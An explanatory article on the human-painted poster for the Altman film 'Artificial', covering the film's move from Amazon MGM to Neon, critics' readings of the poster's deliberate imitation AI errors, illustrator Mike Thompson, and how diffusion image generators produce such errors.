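# The "Artificial" film poster and its imitation AI errors

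## What is "Artificial", and why was its poster likely to be examined closely?

"Artificial" is a comedy-drama by the Italian director Luca Guadagnino about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Thursday 19 November 2026 the film's distributor, Neon, released a poster that looks at first like the work of an image generator, an AI system that produces a picture from a written request or another picture. A plane flies upside down, the sea covers the Golden Gate Bridge, and other details are wrong in ways that people recognise as AI errors, which are mistakes caused by how image generators work. Padilla (2026) reported in *Genios* the next day that a human artist had put them there on purpose. Reason Why's *El cartel de la película sobre OpenAi parece slop* named the illustrator, Mike Thompson, and the studio that worked with him, Gravillis.

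### The film and the events behind it

Andrew Garfield plays Altman. In its press release about buying the film, Neon (2026) listed Yura Borisov as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist; Monica Barbaro as Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer; and Mark Rylance as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who taught Sutskever. Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder. Simon Rich, who used to write for "Saturday Night Live", wrote the script, and Damon Albarn composed the score. Guadagnino, best known for "Call Me by Your Name" and "Challengers", shot the film in San Francisco and Italy. He had directed Garfield once before, in "After the Hunt".

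The story centres on a few days in 2023. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Murati became interim chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, offered Altman a job. Sutskever, who had sided with the board, publicly expressed regret and joined the calls for Altman's return. By 22 November, Altman had agreed terms to come back, with a largely new board. Fortune (2025) counted five days from the dismissal to the return and called the episode an attempted coup.

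Accounts differ on how much else the film covers. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Becomes a Hollywood Story Of Its Own* (2026) describes a dramatisation of the five days, while Neon's release refers to the days leading up to the firing and reinstatement. Monica Castillo's review in The A.V. Club, *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*, describes a longer story that leads to the boardroom crisis. It begins with Sutskever working under Hinton at Google, frustrated by Hinton's caution about safety. Altman and a sceptical Musk recruit him to a new company with high ethical aims. Altman then pushes the company to grow at the expense of those aims, and Sutskever has to decide whether to stand up to Altman, who has been his loudest supporter.

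### From Amazon MGM to Neon

Amazon MGM Studios, not Neon, developed and paid for the film. Fortune, citing The Hollywood Reporter, wrote in June 2025 that the studio was hurrying the project along, though nothing had been formally approved, and that Garfield was the leading contender for the main part. A year later the film was nearly finished, at a cost of about $40 million.

In between, Amazon and OpenAI, the film's subject, had announced a partnership on 27 February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Under the terms both companies published, Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and another $35 billion in the following months once certain conditions were met. OpenAI would also run some of its work on Amazon's own chips, and the two would develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products.

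On 19 June 2026 news broke that Amazon MGM would not release "Artificial". A spokesperson praised Guadagnino and said that the film "will be better served if it were released by a different studio"; TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie ‘Artificial’* prints the full statement. Other buyers then watched the film, and within two days Netflix, A24 and Focus Features had all passed, leaving the smaller company Mubi as the front-runner, according to The Express Tribune's *Mubi emerges as front-runner for Luca Guadagnino’s 'Artificial'* (2026). On 30 June Neon, an independent distributor with a strong awards record, including the best-picture Oscars for "Parasite" and "Anora", announced that it had bought the worldwide rights. It immediately said that "Artificial" would compete in that season's Oscar race.

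Neon declined to tell the Associated Press (2026) how much it paid for the film, and other reports conflict. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino’s AI-Themed “Artificial”* reports an offer of more than $20 million, ahead of a reduced bid from Mubi. It says this would be Neon's most expensive acquisition, above the $15 million it had paid for each of two earlier films. About a week later, Dark Horizons' *More Details On NEON’s “Artificial” Deal* cited the gossip column Page Six as saying that Neon paid nothing up front and took on only the marketing and distribution, at an expected cost of around $20 million. A second source quoted by Page Six disputed that no money had changed hands but would not name a sum. It is therefore unclear whether the $20 million in the first report was a payment to Amazon.

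Amazon has not said that its OpenAI deal caused it to drop the film. The only reason it gave in its statement was that the film would be better off elsewhere. AceShowbiz, relaying TheWrap, reports that Amazon MGM denied dropping the film because of its subject or its portrayal of Altman. An unnamed source "familiar with Amazon's rationale" gave a different explanation to Matthew Belloni of the newsletter Puck, who broke the story. The source said that the finished film was markedly darker than the script and the original pitch, and that Mike Hopkins, who runs Amazon MGM and Prime Video, decided to let it go after watching a cut.

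The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes that account but doubts that it is complete. Hopkins may have made the decision, Siegler argues, but he made it as an Amazon executive who knew about the partnership and had to choose between annoying Altman and annoying Guadagnino and his cast. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* went further and called the withdrawal the starkest case yet of a technology company putting business ahead of creative freedom. TheWrap also asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, which replied that the timing strongly suggested a conflict of interest. The reply is poor evidence because it rested on the timing that everyone else had already noticed.

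The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* put the withdrawal "just days after" the OpenAI deal, but the gap was nearly four months. Three other companies, none of which had just promised OpenAI $50 billion, also turned the film down within days, which fits poorly with the theory that the deal prompted the withdrawal. Dark Horizons, citing Vulture, quotes one executive who admired the film's satire of Silicon Valley but thought it better suited to streaming than to cinemas. The same report mentions a budget overrun and extensive reshoots. The A.V. Club found insiders split, with some suspecting the influence of the powerful people in the story and others thinking the film had simply underwhelmed its buyers.

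Still, the two explanations fit together easily. The Decoder's *Amazon drops its OpenAI drama film after signing a $50 billion deal* cites an insider who says both Altman and Musk come off poorly, and a film that grew darker about Altman would have become more embarrassing to a company in partnership with him. Amazon's investment in OpenAI and its later withdrawal from the film are on record. It is reasonable to suspect that the first led to the second, but nobody has produced a document or a named witness to support this.

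Guadagnino first commented publicly in late June, when he told an Italian interviewer that he could not say much while the situation was ongoing. He did not discuss Amazon's motives, but said the film was concerned with a small technology oligarchy that has "truly radical control" over the identity of whole countries.

### Trailers, reviews and release dates

Neon's campaign began on 8 September 2026 with a first trailer, which Knapp (2026) covered that morning in *Andrew Garfield's Sam Altman Wants to Change the World*. Garfield's Altman drives to an isolated compound, passes through a security gate and opens his laptop in a dim room lined with assault weapons. "Countries will fall", he promises. A fast montage of OpenAI's rise follows. In *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal*, Strange (2026) thought the montage included a glimpse of Dario Amodei, the former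 OpenAI executive who now runs its rival Anthropic. Strange admired how exactly Garfield had copied Altman's walk and found the whole thing sinister. The A.V. Club's writer compared it to a Bond villain's entrance.

The main objection was also based on that comparison. Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, a column for the news site Semafor, argued that turning a great start-up story into a Bond film without James Bond makes it less interesting than what happened. Albergotti noted that on the day the trailer came out, OpenAI became the first AI company to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar award for each. On this view, a company that keeps reaching such milestones while fighting off terrible publicity is a better subject than a man with a wall of guns.

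The objection was to a trailer, and it applies only in part to the film that Castillo reviewed for The A.V. Club on 10 October. She too saw Garfield's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain, and she gave Albergotti some support on the science, finding that the technology comes a distant second to the people. But she thought the heart of the film was Sutskever, whom Borisov plays as too painfully earnest to lie, and she was especially interested in the odd couple the two men make. She gave the film a B and praised the camerawork, in which bright Californian sun keeps making characters, especially Altman, squint or shield their eyes. She also thought it easy to see why such an unflinching portrait might have upset people at a company that has OpenAI as a partner.

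Karlston (2026), in *'Artificial' Trailer*, posted the final trailer on 18 November, the day before the poster appeared. It is harsher about Altman than the first trailer. In one scene he exclaims that he is not a scientist, and in another he plays Candy Crush on his phone while his colleagues implore him to take AI safety more seriously. Strange (2026), in *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*, took the film to be about Altman's alleged recklessness over safety and his loose relationship with the truth. Strange also asked whether Guadagnino and Rich got the details right, which cannot be determined from trailers.

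The film's release plans changed several times. Amazon MGM had intended an early 2027 release and perhaps a premiere at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. After the sale there was talk of a Venice premiere, but on 10 July mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial' Bypasses Fall Festival Circuit* (2026) reported that the film would probably skip the big autumn festivals. Neon chose 25 December 2026 for selected American cinemas, early enough for that year's Oscars, and 8 January 2027 for the wide release. Reason Why also gives 8 January for Spain. The date reported for Italy, 22 January, is less certain. When the poster appeared, very few people had seen the film, and most people who looked at the poster knew "Artificial" from two hostile trailers and the quarrel over Amazon.

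### An audience already looking for AI

Viewers also had practice in judging AI-generated images. Image generators reached a wide public in 2022, when Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* introduced them as tools having a cultural moment. One of its examples was OpenAI's DALL-E 2. By 2026, much of the audience for film art was suspicious of such pictures and dismissed cheap, mass-produced AI content as "AI slop".

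Fans had begun to search official posters for signs of AI. When HBO issued a set of retro-style posters for its horror series "IT: Welcome to Derry", they disagreed about whether a person or a machine had made them. Creative Bloq's *New IT poster AI conspiracy proves the internet has trust issues* treats the dispute as one of many and attributes it partly to improvements in AI pictures and partly to stigma, since many creative workers see AI as a way of cutting corners. In August 2026, three months before Neon's poster, *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy* (Foley, 2026) linked a dispute over that film's concept art to an earlier one over "Spider-Man: Brand New Day", as signs of a wider problem.

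Someone in this frame of mind can become suspicious without finding a mistake, because a picture can also cause the uncanny valley effect, the unease people feel at something that looks almost, but not quite, real or human. Reason Why describes the "Artificial" poster in roughly these terms. At first it seems to be an ordinary picture of Garfield in a wood with San Francisco behind him, but it becomes unsettling on a closer look.

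The film's subject gave people a further reason to look closely. OpenAI sells image generation, so a distributor caught using it to advertise an attack on OpenAI's chief executive would have been easy to criticize. The mistakes could also have been part of the joke. Two days after the release, Fear (2026) compared the poster to a game of "spot the slop" in *This human-made AI poster proves we've officially gone full circle*.

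## What does the poster show, and what might its odd details mean?

The poster shows Andrew Garfield, as Altman, walking along a hillside path among trees, with San Francisco Bay, the Golden Gate Bridge and mountains in the background. One hand reaches out towards the viewer, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial' Unveils Bizarre New Poster With Hidden AI Errors* (2026), and the picture caption in Fear's article has him "heading into the woods". His face and the lettering on his backpack are visible, so he is presumably half turned to look behind him. Reason Why found a label in tiny vertical type along the lower right edge, stating that people rather than AI made the work.

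### The odd details

Reporters found at least eight things wrong with this scene and treat them as imitation errors, meaning deliberate copies of AI errors. The longest lists are Padilla's in *Genios* and the one in *La locandina di “Artificial” di Guadagnino si è fatta notare* (2026), a short article in the Italian online newspaper Il Post.

| Detail | Where it is | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
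| A face, with a very long nose | In the tree next to Garfield | *Genios*, Il Post, Reason Why, IBTimes UK |
| Snakes in place of branches | On the tree | *Genios*, Reason Why |
| An upside-down plane | In the sky | *Genios*, Il Post, Reason Why, IBTimes UK |
| The Golden Gate Bridge under water | In the bay below the path | *Genios*, Il Post, Reason Why, IBTimes UK |
| A road that runs into a green hillside | Low in the landscape, near the bridge | *Genios*, IBTimes UK |
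| A black hole like an animal's burrow | Under a tree, where Garfield's path leads | *Genios* |
| Glowing eyes and overdrawn features | Garfield's face | Il Post |
| Lettering like a logo made with AI in seconds | Garfield's backpack | Il Post |

All four outlets mention the face, the plane and the bridge, but they disagree about how far the bridge has sunk. Genios describes it as covered by the sea, Reason Why as submerged, Il Post as sinking, and IBTimes UK as partly under water. All four recognised it, so some of it probably shows above the surface. Reason Why also lists a bridge that leads nowhere, which could be a ninth detail or another description of the road into the hillside.

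Garfield's face is the least certain of the imitation AI errors. Il Post lists its heavy features and the strange light in the eyes among the details that do not add up. Nobody could attribute the upside-down plane to style, but illustrators of film posters often exaggerate an actor's features. A viewer therefore cannot easily tell whether Thompson was imitating an image generator when he painted the face or just making a dramatic portrait.

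### Messages or only mistakes?

Within a day of the release, fans were trying to work out what the poster's details meant. IBTimes UK reports that some compared it to an I Spy puzzle, in which players search a crowded picture for particular objects. Fear's article calls it an "Easter egg hunt", after the hidden jokes and references that film-makers leave for attentive viewers. Only the second comparison implies that the details have a meaning, because an Easter egg normally refers to something, whereas an object in an I Spy puzzle only has to be found.

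In *Genios*, Padilla argues that the details that look like mistakes are really messages, and suggests what four of them might be about. Il Post gives a simpler explanation for the whole picture, reporting that Thompson scattered fake errors around the scene to produce the uncanny valley effect. By that account, the plane may be upside down only to look wrong.

Il Post says Thompson intended an uncanny valley effect but does not quote him, and none of this coverage attributes any other intention to him. *Genios*, Il Post and Reason Why do not quote Thompson, Gravillis, Neon or Guadagnino on what any detail stands for. Padilla presents the meanings as possible interpretations and does not claim that the makers have confirmed them.

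Thompson could have had both purposes. Almost any impossible object would unsettle a viewer, so wanting to unsettle people does not explain why he chose these. A long-nosed face and a tree full of snakes already have well-known associations, and an illustrator would know that. There is much less reason to look for a hidden meaning in the plane and the backpack.

### Padilla's readings and the film

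The film offers some evidence, because several critics described it before the poster existed. Ryan (2026) wrote *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* the day after the film's world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. Castillo reviewed it for The A.V. Club later that week. Yorke (2026) reviewed it in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* in early November, after a screening at the London Film Festival. The poster could not have influenced any of them, so any detail in it that matches their descriptions counts for a little more.

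Padilla thinks the face in the tree looks like Pinocchio, the wooden puppet whose nose grows when he lies. In *Genios*, the lies are all those told about AI's development and abilities. A narrower reading, that the lies are Altman's own, has better support because the film portrays him as a manipulator and Sutskever as unable to lie. Ryan was reminded of "The Wolf of Wall Street", Martin Scorsese's film about a crooked stockbroker, and thought the main difference was that this time the man in charge has the future of humanity in his hands.

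Yorke finds Altman the only consistent character among the film's many "talented grifters" because he "never feigns benevolence". This seems to count against this reading, since someone who doesn't pretend to be good is an odd choice for Pinocchio. But the same review calls Altman Sutskever's "faux bestie", so Yorke hardly thinks him honest. Altman may be open about his ambition and still deceive his friends.

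Padilla's broader version, about lies told of AI in general, is harder to connect with the film. Yorke says "Artificial" is about AI only as much as "The Social Network" is about Facebook, which is "not much". The best link is Altman's job as a salesman, since The A.V. Club introduces him as a "hypeman". Padilla does not mention that Pinocchio, in Carlo Collodi's story, is also an artificial boy, carved from a talking piece of wood, who wants to become a real one. A face in a tree suits that part of the story at least as well as the lying, and Castillo's Sutskever dreams of computers that can think for themselves. This reading is also a guess, but it fits the film's title.

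Padilla suggests that the submerged bridge refers to global warming or, more directly, to the amount of water AI needs to function. Neither explanation has much to do with the film the critics describe. Yorke finds its tension in human relationships, and Castillo finds it in the conflict between speed and safety. The poster also shows far too much water to fit the second explanation well. Data centres use water to cool their computers, so the obvious way to depict that would be an empty reservoir.

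The bridge works better as a general image of disaster than as a reference to the climate. A famous landmark sinking into the sea is a familiar image of this kind, and it would suit the film's mood. Yorke calls "Artificial" a "straight-faced horror film", and Castillo, writing in The A.V. Club, compares its score to a funeral dirge and says the characters might as well be sitting on a bomb. Thompson probably chose this landmark because the story takes place largely in San Francisco.

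*Genios* says only that the road could refer to progress, which could mean that something is blocking progress or that progress itself is heading for a wall. The first reading does not fit the plot well, because nobody stops OpenAI for long. Yorke describes alliances forming and breaking while "the wheel keeps spinning until the bitter end". The second is closer to the critics' descriptions of the film. Castillo describes an Altman who has bet everything on speed, and the film gives the sceptics, especially Hinton, a good part of the argument. Ryan describes the film's subject as "the technology that will, in theory, make us all obsolete", which would make the hillside the end of the road for people in general. But a blocked road would suit nearly any film about the dangers of technology, so the match is weak evidence of what Thompson intended.

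The hole under the tree reminds Padilla of the one Alice falls down on her way to Wonderland. It could be the entrance to a world with no apparent rules of logic. The critics mention nothing that corresponds to it directly, although a company dismissing its chief executive and taking him back within five days is somewhat like Wonderland. This reading also accounts for the rest of the picture, because in a world without logic planes can fly upside down and roads can end in hillsides without each detail needing its own meaning. It is therefore the easiest of Padilla's suggestions to combine with the purpose Il Post attributes to Thompson.

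### A wanderer above the sea of slop

The German critic Bos looked at the composition as a whole in *Kinoplakat für „Artificial“*, an article for the Cologne newspaper Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger. Its headline calls the poster "the wanderer above the sea of slop", a pun on Caspar David Friedrich's painting "Wanderer above the Sea of Fog" (about 1818). In the painting, a man in a dark coat stands on a rock with his back to the viewer and looks out over a valley full of fog, with peaks rising through it.

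Both pictures place a single walker on high ground above a landscape that has partly disappeared. Fog often hides the Golden Gate Bridge, and Thompson has put the sea where the fog would be. The main difference is that Garfield shows his face and holds out a hand, while Friedrich's wanderer faces away from the viewer, who can only look where he is looking.

Friedrich's painting is a standard image of the exceptional individual alone before something vast, and part of the film fits that image. Castillo says in The A.V. Club that the film examines the cult of personality around men like Altman and its good and bad effects. Yet Altman is seldom alone in the film, which Yorke says mostly takes Sutskever's point of view. A mock-heroic Altman on a hilltop would be a fair joke about his reputation. It is uncertain whether Thompson had Friedrich in mind, because almost any painting of a hiker above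 a view looks a little like the "Wanderer."

### The snakes and the outstretched hand

Padilla does not interpret the snakes or the plane, and a picture caption in *Genios* says that the plane makes no sense. The snakes are easier to interpret, since a snake in a tree recalls the serpent in the Garden of Eden, which tempts Eve with forbidden knowledge. Two weeks before the poster came out, Yorke described the film in similar terms, saying that Sutskever only wanted to change the world but "inadvertently made a pact with the Devil". The phrase is a figure of speech, and the critics do not report any snakes in the film, but temptation is still closer to its plot than rising seas are.

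The walk and the outstretched hand have the clearest counterparts in the film, though they are not errors and Padilla does not discuss them. The A.V. Club calls Altman an "enthusiastic hiker", which would explain the path and the backpack. Castillo also describes a shot in which the camera closes in on Garfield's hand as Altman embraces Sutskever and welcomes him into the group. On the poster the hand reaches towards the viewer. If the poster echoes this shot, the viewer would be in Sutskever's position, and Altman would be inviting him along a path that ends in a dark hole.

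## Who made the poster, how did the public find out, and how did people react?

Neon released the poster on Thursday 19 November, and by 10:27 GMT the next morning IBTimes UK was reporting that human artists had made it. Padilla, writing in *Genios* the same day, attributed it to an unnamed artist at Gravillis. Padilla did not mention Neon's making-of video or the label on the poster marking it as human-made.

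### The first four days

Reason Why's *La película “Artificial” juega con la cultura de la IA*, published on Monday 23 November, includes the video and, directly below it, a link to Neon's original Instagram post. Instagram encodes each post's creation time in the code at the end of its address. This post was created at 20:00:18 GMT on 19 November, or noon in Los Angeles. The link seems to be a credit for the video. If so, Neon published the poster and the explanatory video on the same day. If the link leads to the poster instead, the video followed sometime before Monday morning, when Reason Why and Il Post both described it.

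There is little evidence that Neon let people accuse it of using AI for a while before revealing Thompson's role. IBTimes UK describes a guessing game about strange details, not a quarrel with Neon. Some viewers may well have falsely claimed that AI made the poster, but the press began to contradict them the next morning.

The poster's label may have revealed even earlier that humans made it. Reason Why quotes the label in Spanish as "Obra creada por humanos" ("work created by humans") and sees it as a twist on the usual warning that a picture is AI-generated. The Spanish is probably a translation, most likely of "Art Made by Humans", which Il Post gives as Neon's caption for the video. Il Post does not say that the phrase is also on the poster.

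The first version of the poster probably had this line, since the label suits the joke so well, but the earliest reports do not confirm it. If the line was there, the answer was in the picture from the start. Padilla looked closely enough to find a burrow under a tree but did not mention the label. Tiny sideways lettering at the edge of a crowded picture would be easy to miss on a phone.

### Mike Thompson and Gravillis

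Thompson is an experienced commercial artist. The Gnomon Workshop's *Mike Thompson*, a profile on a training site for artists, credits him with more than thirty years in the industry and two Clio Awards (advertising prizes) for work on "Hidden Figures" and "Deadpool 2". He also sculpts digital models for toys and collectibles and is a senior character artist at the video-game company ZeniMax Online Studios.

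He described his career in *Mike Thompson*, an interview from about 2021 on the website of the painting program Corel Painter. His father brought home comic books when he got good marks at school, and he drew the superheroes all day. In 2003 he decided to leave the fashion industry, went to New York and knocked on magazine publishers' doors. Small illustrations for magazines such as Vibe and XXL led to bigger ones, then to work for Coca-Cola, Warner Brothers and Marvel. A picture he had recently finished, of the rapper Ol' Dirty Bastard in front of the Brooklyn Bridge, has something in common with the "Artificial" poster.

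Thompson also had experience imitating other artists. He told the interviewer that he went to see many films mainly because Drew Struzan, the illustrator known for the "Star Wars" and "Indiana Jones" posters, had painted their posters. He loved mimicking the styles of Struzan and other artists on a computer. Copying an image generator's mistakes uses some of the same skills.

Kenny Gravillis and his wife, DeAnna, founded their Los Angeles studio in 2000 (Albiniak, 2025, *Gravillis Celebrates 25 Years of Making Movie-Poster Magic*). He grew up in East London and started out in the art department of the hip-hop label Def Jam (Clios, *Kenny Gravillis*). The studio had already made posters for "Dune", "Sinners" and Guadagnino's "Challengers". It has also designed all of Spike Lee's posters since "Chi-Raq" in 2015 and the branding for two years of the Oscars (MUBI, *Movie Poster of the Week*).

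Reports differ on how Thompson is connected to the studio. *Genios* describes the artist as part of Gravillis, while The Gnomon Workshop calls Thompson a freelancer. In the *Mike Thompson* interview, he says he has worked for a number of years with a Los Angeles company, transcribed as "Gravless Ink", evidently a mishearing of Gravillis Inc. Most likely he is a freelancer whom the studio hires regularly, and Padilla mistook him for an employee.

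It is harder to say who thought of the joke. Il Post credits Thompson with choosing the style and scattering the errors. Reason Why says that Neon created the poster with Thompson and Gravillis. The design studio's usual way of working gives some support to the second version. In TVREV's *How Do Iconic TV And Movie Posters Get Made?*, Kenny Gravillis says that he oversees about 20 creatives, designers and illustrators in a company of about 35. He says a single job can go back and forth through hundreds of options before "they pick a poster", where "they" presumably means the client. Thompson may therefore have invented all the errors while working to somebody else's idea. Neon must at least have approved a poster that looked like AI slop.

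### Brushes or a screen?

Thompson's working habits suggest that he painted the poster on a screen, although Bos's article calls it hand-painted. In the *Mike Thompson* interview, he says that he does all his work in Painter and then corrects some of the colours in Adobe Photoshop. He works on a 32-inch Cintiq, a monitor that artists can draw on directly, and is glad that he doesn't need a sketchbook. He begins nearly everything with two digital tools, one that imitates coloured pencil and one that imitates scratchboard, a technique of scraping lines through a dark surface.

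For film posters he has a particular method of capturing an actor's face:

1. He draws the face in Painter.
2. He opens the drawing in Photoshop and uses the "liquify" tool, which pushes and stretches parts of a picture, until the likeness is right.
3. He goes back to Painter and paints over the result to make it look clean.

This can reasonably be called painting by hand, although the computer does some of the work. Thompson also likes a Painter feature called clone auto-painting, which converts an existing picture into brushstrokes. He hates starting on a white page, so he often converts random pictures this way and paints on top, keeping any "happy accidents". The feature reworks a picture that the artist supplies, whereas an image generator produces a new scene from a request. Still, Thompson's pictures involved some automation even before image generators became popular.

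He may have worked differently on "Artificial". The interview is about five years older than the poster, and Photoshop has since added an image generator. The campaign advertises human work, which would also have been a good reason to use real paint. Still, a digital painting is by far the most likely answer, and it fits every description of the poster in the press.

### How much the video proves

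The making-of video could show whether Thompson used brushes or a screen, but neither Reason Why nor Il Post mentions his tools when describing it. Reason Why says only that the video sets out the working process, and Il Post says only that it shows Thompson's work.

The video is good evidence that Thompson worked on the poster. It links the picture to a real illustrator who has a reputation to lose and who had painted film posters for years before anyone needed to prove that a person made them. It is also ordinary for a film poster studio to use an illustrator it already knows, as this one is said to have done. Lying would have been reckless, because a disgruntled designer with a copy of the working files could have exposed it and caused a scandal.

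But the video cannot rule out that AI helped at some stage. Neon chose what to show, and painting over a generated picture can look much like painting from imagination. The video also cannot show where an idea came from or what the artist used for reference.

Thompson's own career includes a harmless example of how film can mislead people about how a picture was made. In 2003 he appeared in a Coca-Cola commercial as an artist in a loft, painting the musicians featured in it, including the hip-hop band The Roots. The painting was his own work, but he explains in the *Mike Thompson* interview that he had made all of it in Corel Painter, and that the production team had printed it on a canvas 20 feet by 12. One version of the commercial made it look as if he had painted it with spray cans. In the other, he sprayed something clear and the finished picture appeared through "the magic of post-production".

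A fuller record of how the poster was made, such as dated sketches or the layered working files, would be more convincing. An expert could check the files to see whether the upside-down plane was drawn stroke by stroke or appeared all at once. Il Post and Reason Why mention no such evidence apart from the video. The label is much weaker evidence because anyone can print one.

Neither outlet reports anyone disputing Neon's account. However, most of the press reports probably depend on what Neon said or showed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. There is no good reason to doubt that Thompson painted the poster, but the stronger claim that nobody used AI at any stage depends largely on trusting Neon and the people it hired.

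### From "it looks fake" to "genius"

Padilla writes in *Genios* that the poster at first looks false and seems to contain lapses of logic. It reminded Padilla of AI pictures in which a door has several knobs, placed so that nobody could open it, or in which letter-like shapes replace words. Other viewers treated the oddities as a puzzle, and some of them made the I Spy comparison that IBTimes UK reported. These accounts do not show how many people thought the poster was AI-generated, how many disliked it for that reason, or how many saw the joke at once.

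Il Post says that people noticed the poster much more than they normally notice a film poster, and the coverage supports this. Within four days, articles had appeared in English, Spanish and Italian, and Reason Why and Il Post published theirs thirteen minutes apart. But journalists pick up stories from one another, so coverage is only a rough guide to public interest.

The writers who knew that a human had made the poster were mostly delighted. Padilla's headline in *Genios* calls the poster's makers geniuses, and the headline on Bos's article in Germany calls the poster a stroke of genius. Reason Why called it "ingenious". Fear (2026), in *This movie poster is one big AI slop Easter egg hunt*, teased a "surprising secret". Another version of that headline said "we've officially gone full circle", presumably because image generators learned from pictures by humans and a human has now learned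 from theirs.

Padilla, Il Post and Reason Why do not quote anyone who went on objecting after learning the truth. Such people may well exist, but writers who enjoy a clever trick are more likely to cover the poster than someone who found it ugly and scrolled past. The video also addresses only the complaint that Neon used AI, not the objections that the picture is ugly or that imitating slop is a poor use of a fine illustrator.

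Padilla makes the most ambitious case for the poster in *Genios*, arguing that a human can copy an AI's errors and give them a meaning, whereas an AI could never have such an intention. Even if that is true of AI, it does not show that Neon needed a human painter. Someone at Neon could have asked an image generator for an upside-down plane and a sunken bridge, and the intention would have been that person's. Thompson's version is better mainly because it leaves less doubt about what is deliberate. In a generated picture, a viewer could not easily tell the requested errors from those the generator added by itself. Thompson may have kept some accidental brushstrokes, but the upside-down plane was clearly deliberate.

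## Do the poster's errors resemble the ones image generators make?

The lettering on the backpack, the snakes that serve as branches and the road that ends in a hillside closely resemble real AI errors. The upside-down plane, the sunken bridge and the long-nosed face are much less typical. Image generators usually get the form of ordinary things slightly wrong, and they seldom put a well-formed thing in an absurd place unless someone asks for it.

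### From a request to a picture

Most of the image generators released to the public in 2022 used a method called diffusion, and many current ones still use it or a closely related method. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers add noise to pictures and train a model to remove it a little at a time. The trained model can start from pure noise, like the static on an old television, and refine it into a new picture.

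During training, the developers try to make one quantity as small as possible. In its standard form it is:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\left\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,c)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

- $x_0$ is a picture from the training collection, and $c$ is its caption, converted into numbers.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $t$ sets how much of it goes into the picture.
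- $x_t$ is the noisy picture, a mixture of $x_0$ and $\varepsilon$.
- $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ is the model's prediction of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $\lVert\ldots\rVert^2$ squares the difference between the real and the predicted noise at every point and adds up the squares.
- $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over many pictures, captions, samples of noise and values of $t$.
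- $L(\theta)$ is the resulting average error.

A model that can predict the noise in a picture can also help to remove it. When someone types a request, a diffusion generator goes through these steps:

1. A text encoder converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The generator fills a canvas with random noise. The canvas is usually a compressed form of the picture, with far fewer numbers than the finished version has pixels.
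3. The model predicts the noise, with the request as a guide, and the generator subtracts part of it.
4. The generator repeats the third step many times. Broad shapes and colours tend to emerge first and fine detail last.
5. A decoder expands the compressed result into the full picture.

Many generators make two predictions at each step, one with the request and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them. This makes the picture follow the request more closely.

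*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes two other designs. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 learns a straighter route from noise to picture, which can reduce the number of steps. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 builds a picture by predicting one small visual unit after another, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

OpenAI added a planning stage in April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the model researches the request, plans the composition and works out where things should be in relation to each other before it starts on the picture. It can also search the web at this stage.

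### Where the errors come from

The formula above has no term for fingers, words or bridges. Abdoli and colleagues note that none of the designs they describe explicitly represents a requirement such as "exactly four objects" or a sign that reads "OPEN". The model has to meet such requirements through a smooth mapping from words to pixels, which works much better for a colour palette or the general layout of a scene. The formula also adds up the error over the whole picture, and an extra finger covers so little of it that the mistake probably adds very little to the total the model is trained to reduce.

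Image generators do badly at lettering because a slight distortion that would leave a leaf recognizable can make an E unrecognizable as a letter. The rating guide in *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generators, gives "#di%et@es" in place of "diabetes" as an example. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) reports blurred, cropped and invented text, and finds that the errors become more severe as the text gets longer.

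Wrong counts have the same cause. Abdoli and colleagues asked four generators for a swimming competition with four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. Hunyuan drew three boys, numbered the blocks "5/4, 2/5, and 8/6" and added splashes before anyone had reached the water. FLUX.2 got the boys and the numbers right but drew the officials' hands badly. Drawing a hand also requires the right count, and fingers look alike, bend in many ways and often hide one another, so a sixth finger can look natural next to the fifth.

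Objects merge because the model has no list of the objects in the scene and where each one ends. In a picture of a car-shaped mailbox from the same test, FLUX.2 ran a support post through a tyre. The guide by Kamali and colleagues shows a couple whose fingers merge and a backpack strap that becomes part of a shirt.

Impossible structures are a larger version of this problem. Each part of a staircase can fit the part beside it while the whole makes no sense, as in the guide's picture of stairs with a different number of steps on either side of a man. Light is difficult because parts of the picture that are far apart have to be lit consistently by the same sun, which may be outside the frame. A shadow at the wrong angle can look fine until somebody compares it with another one.

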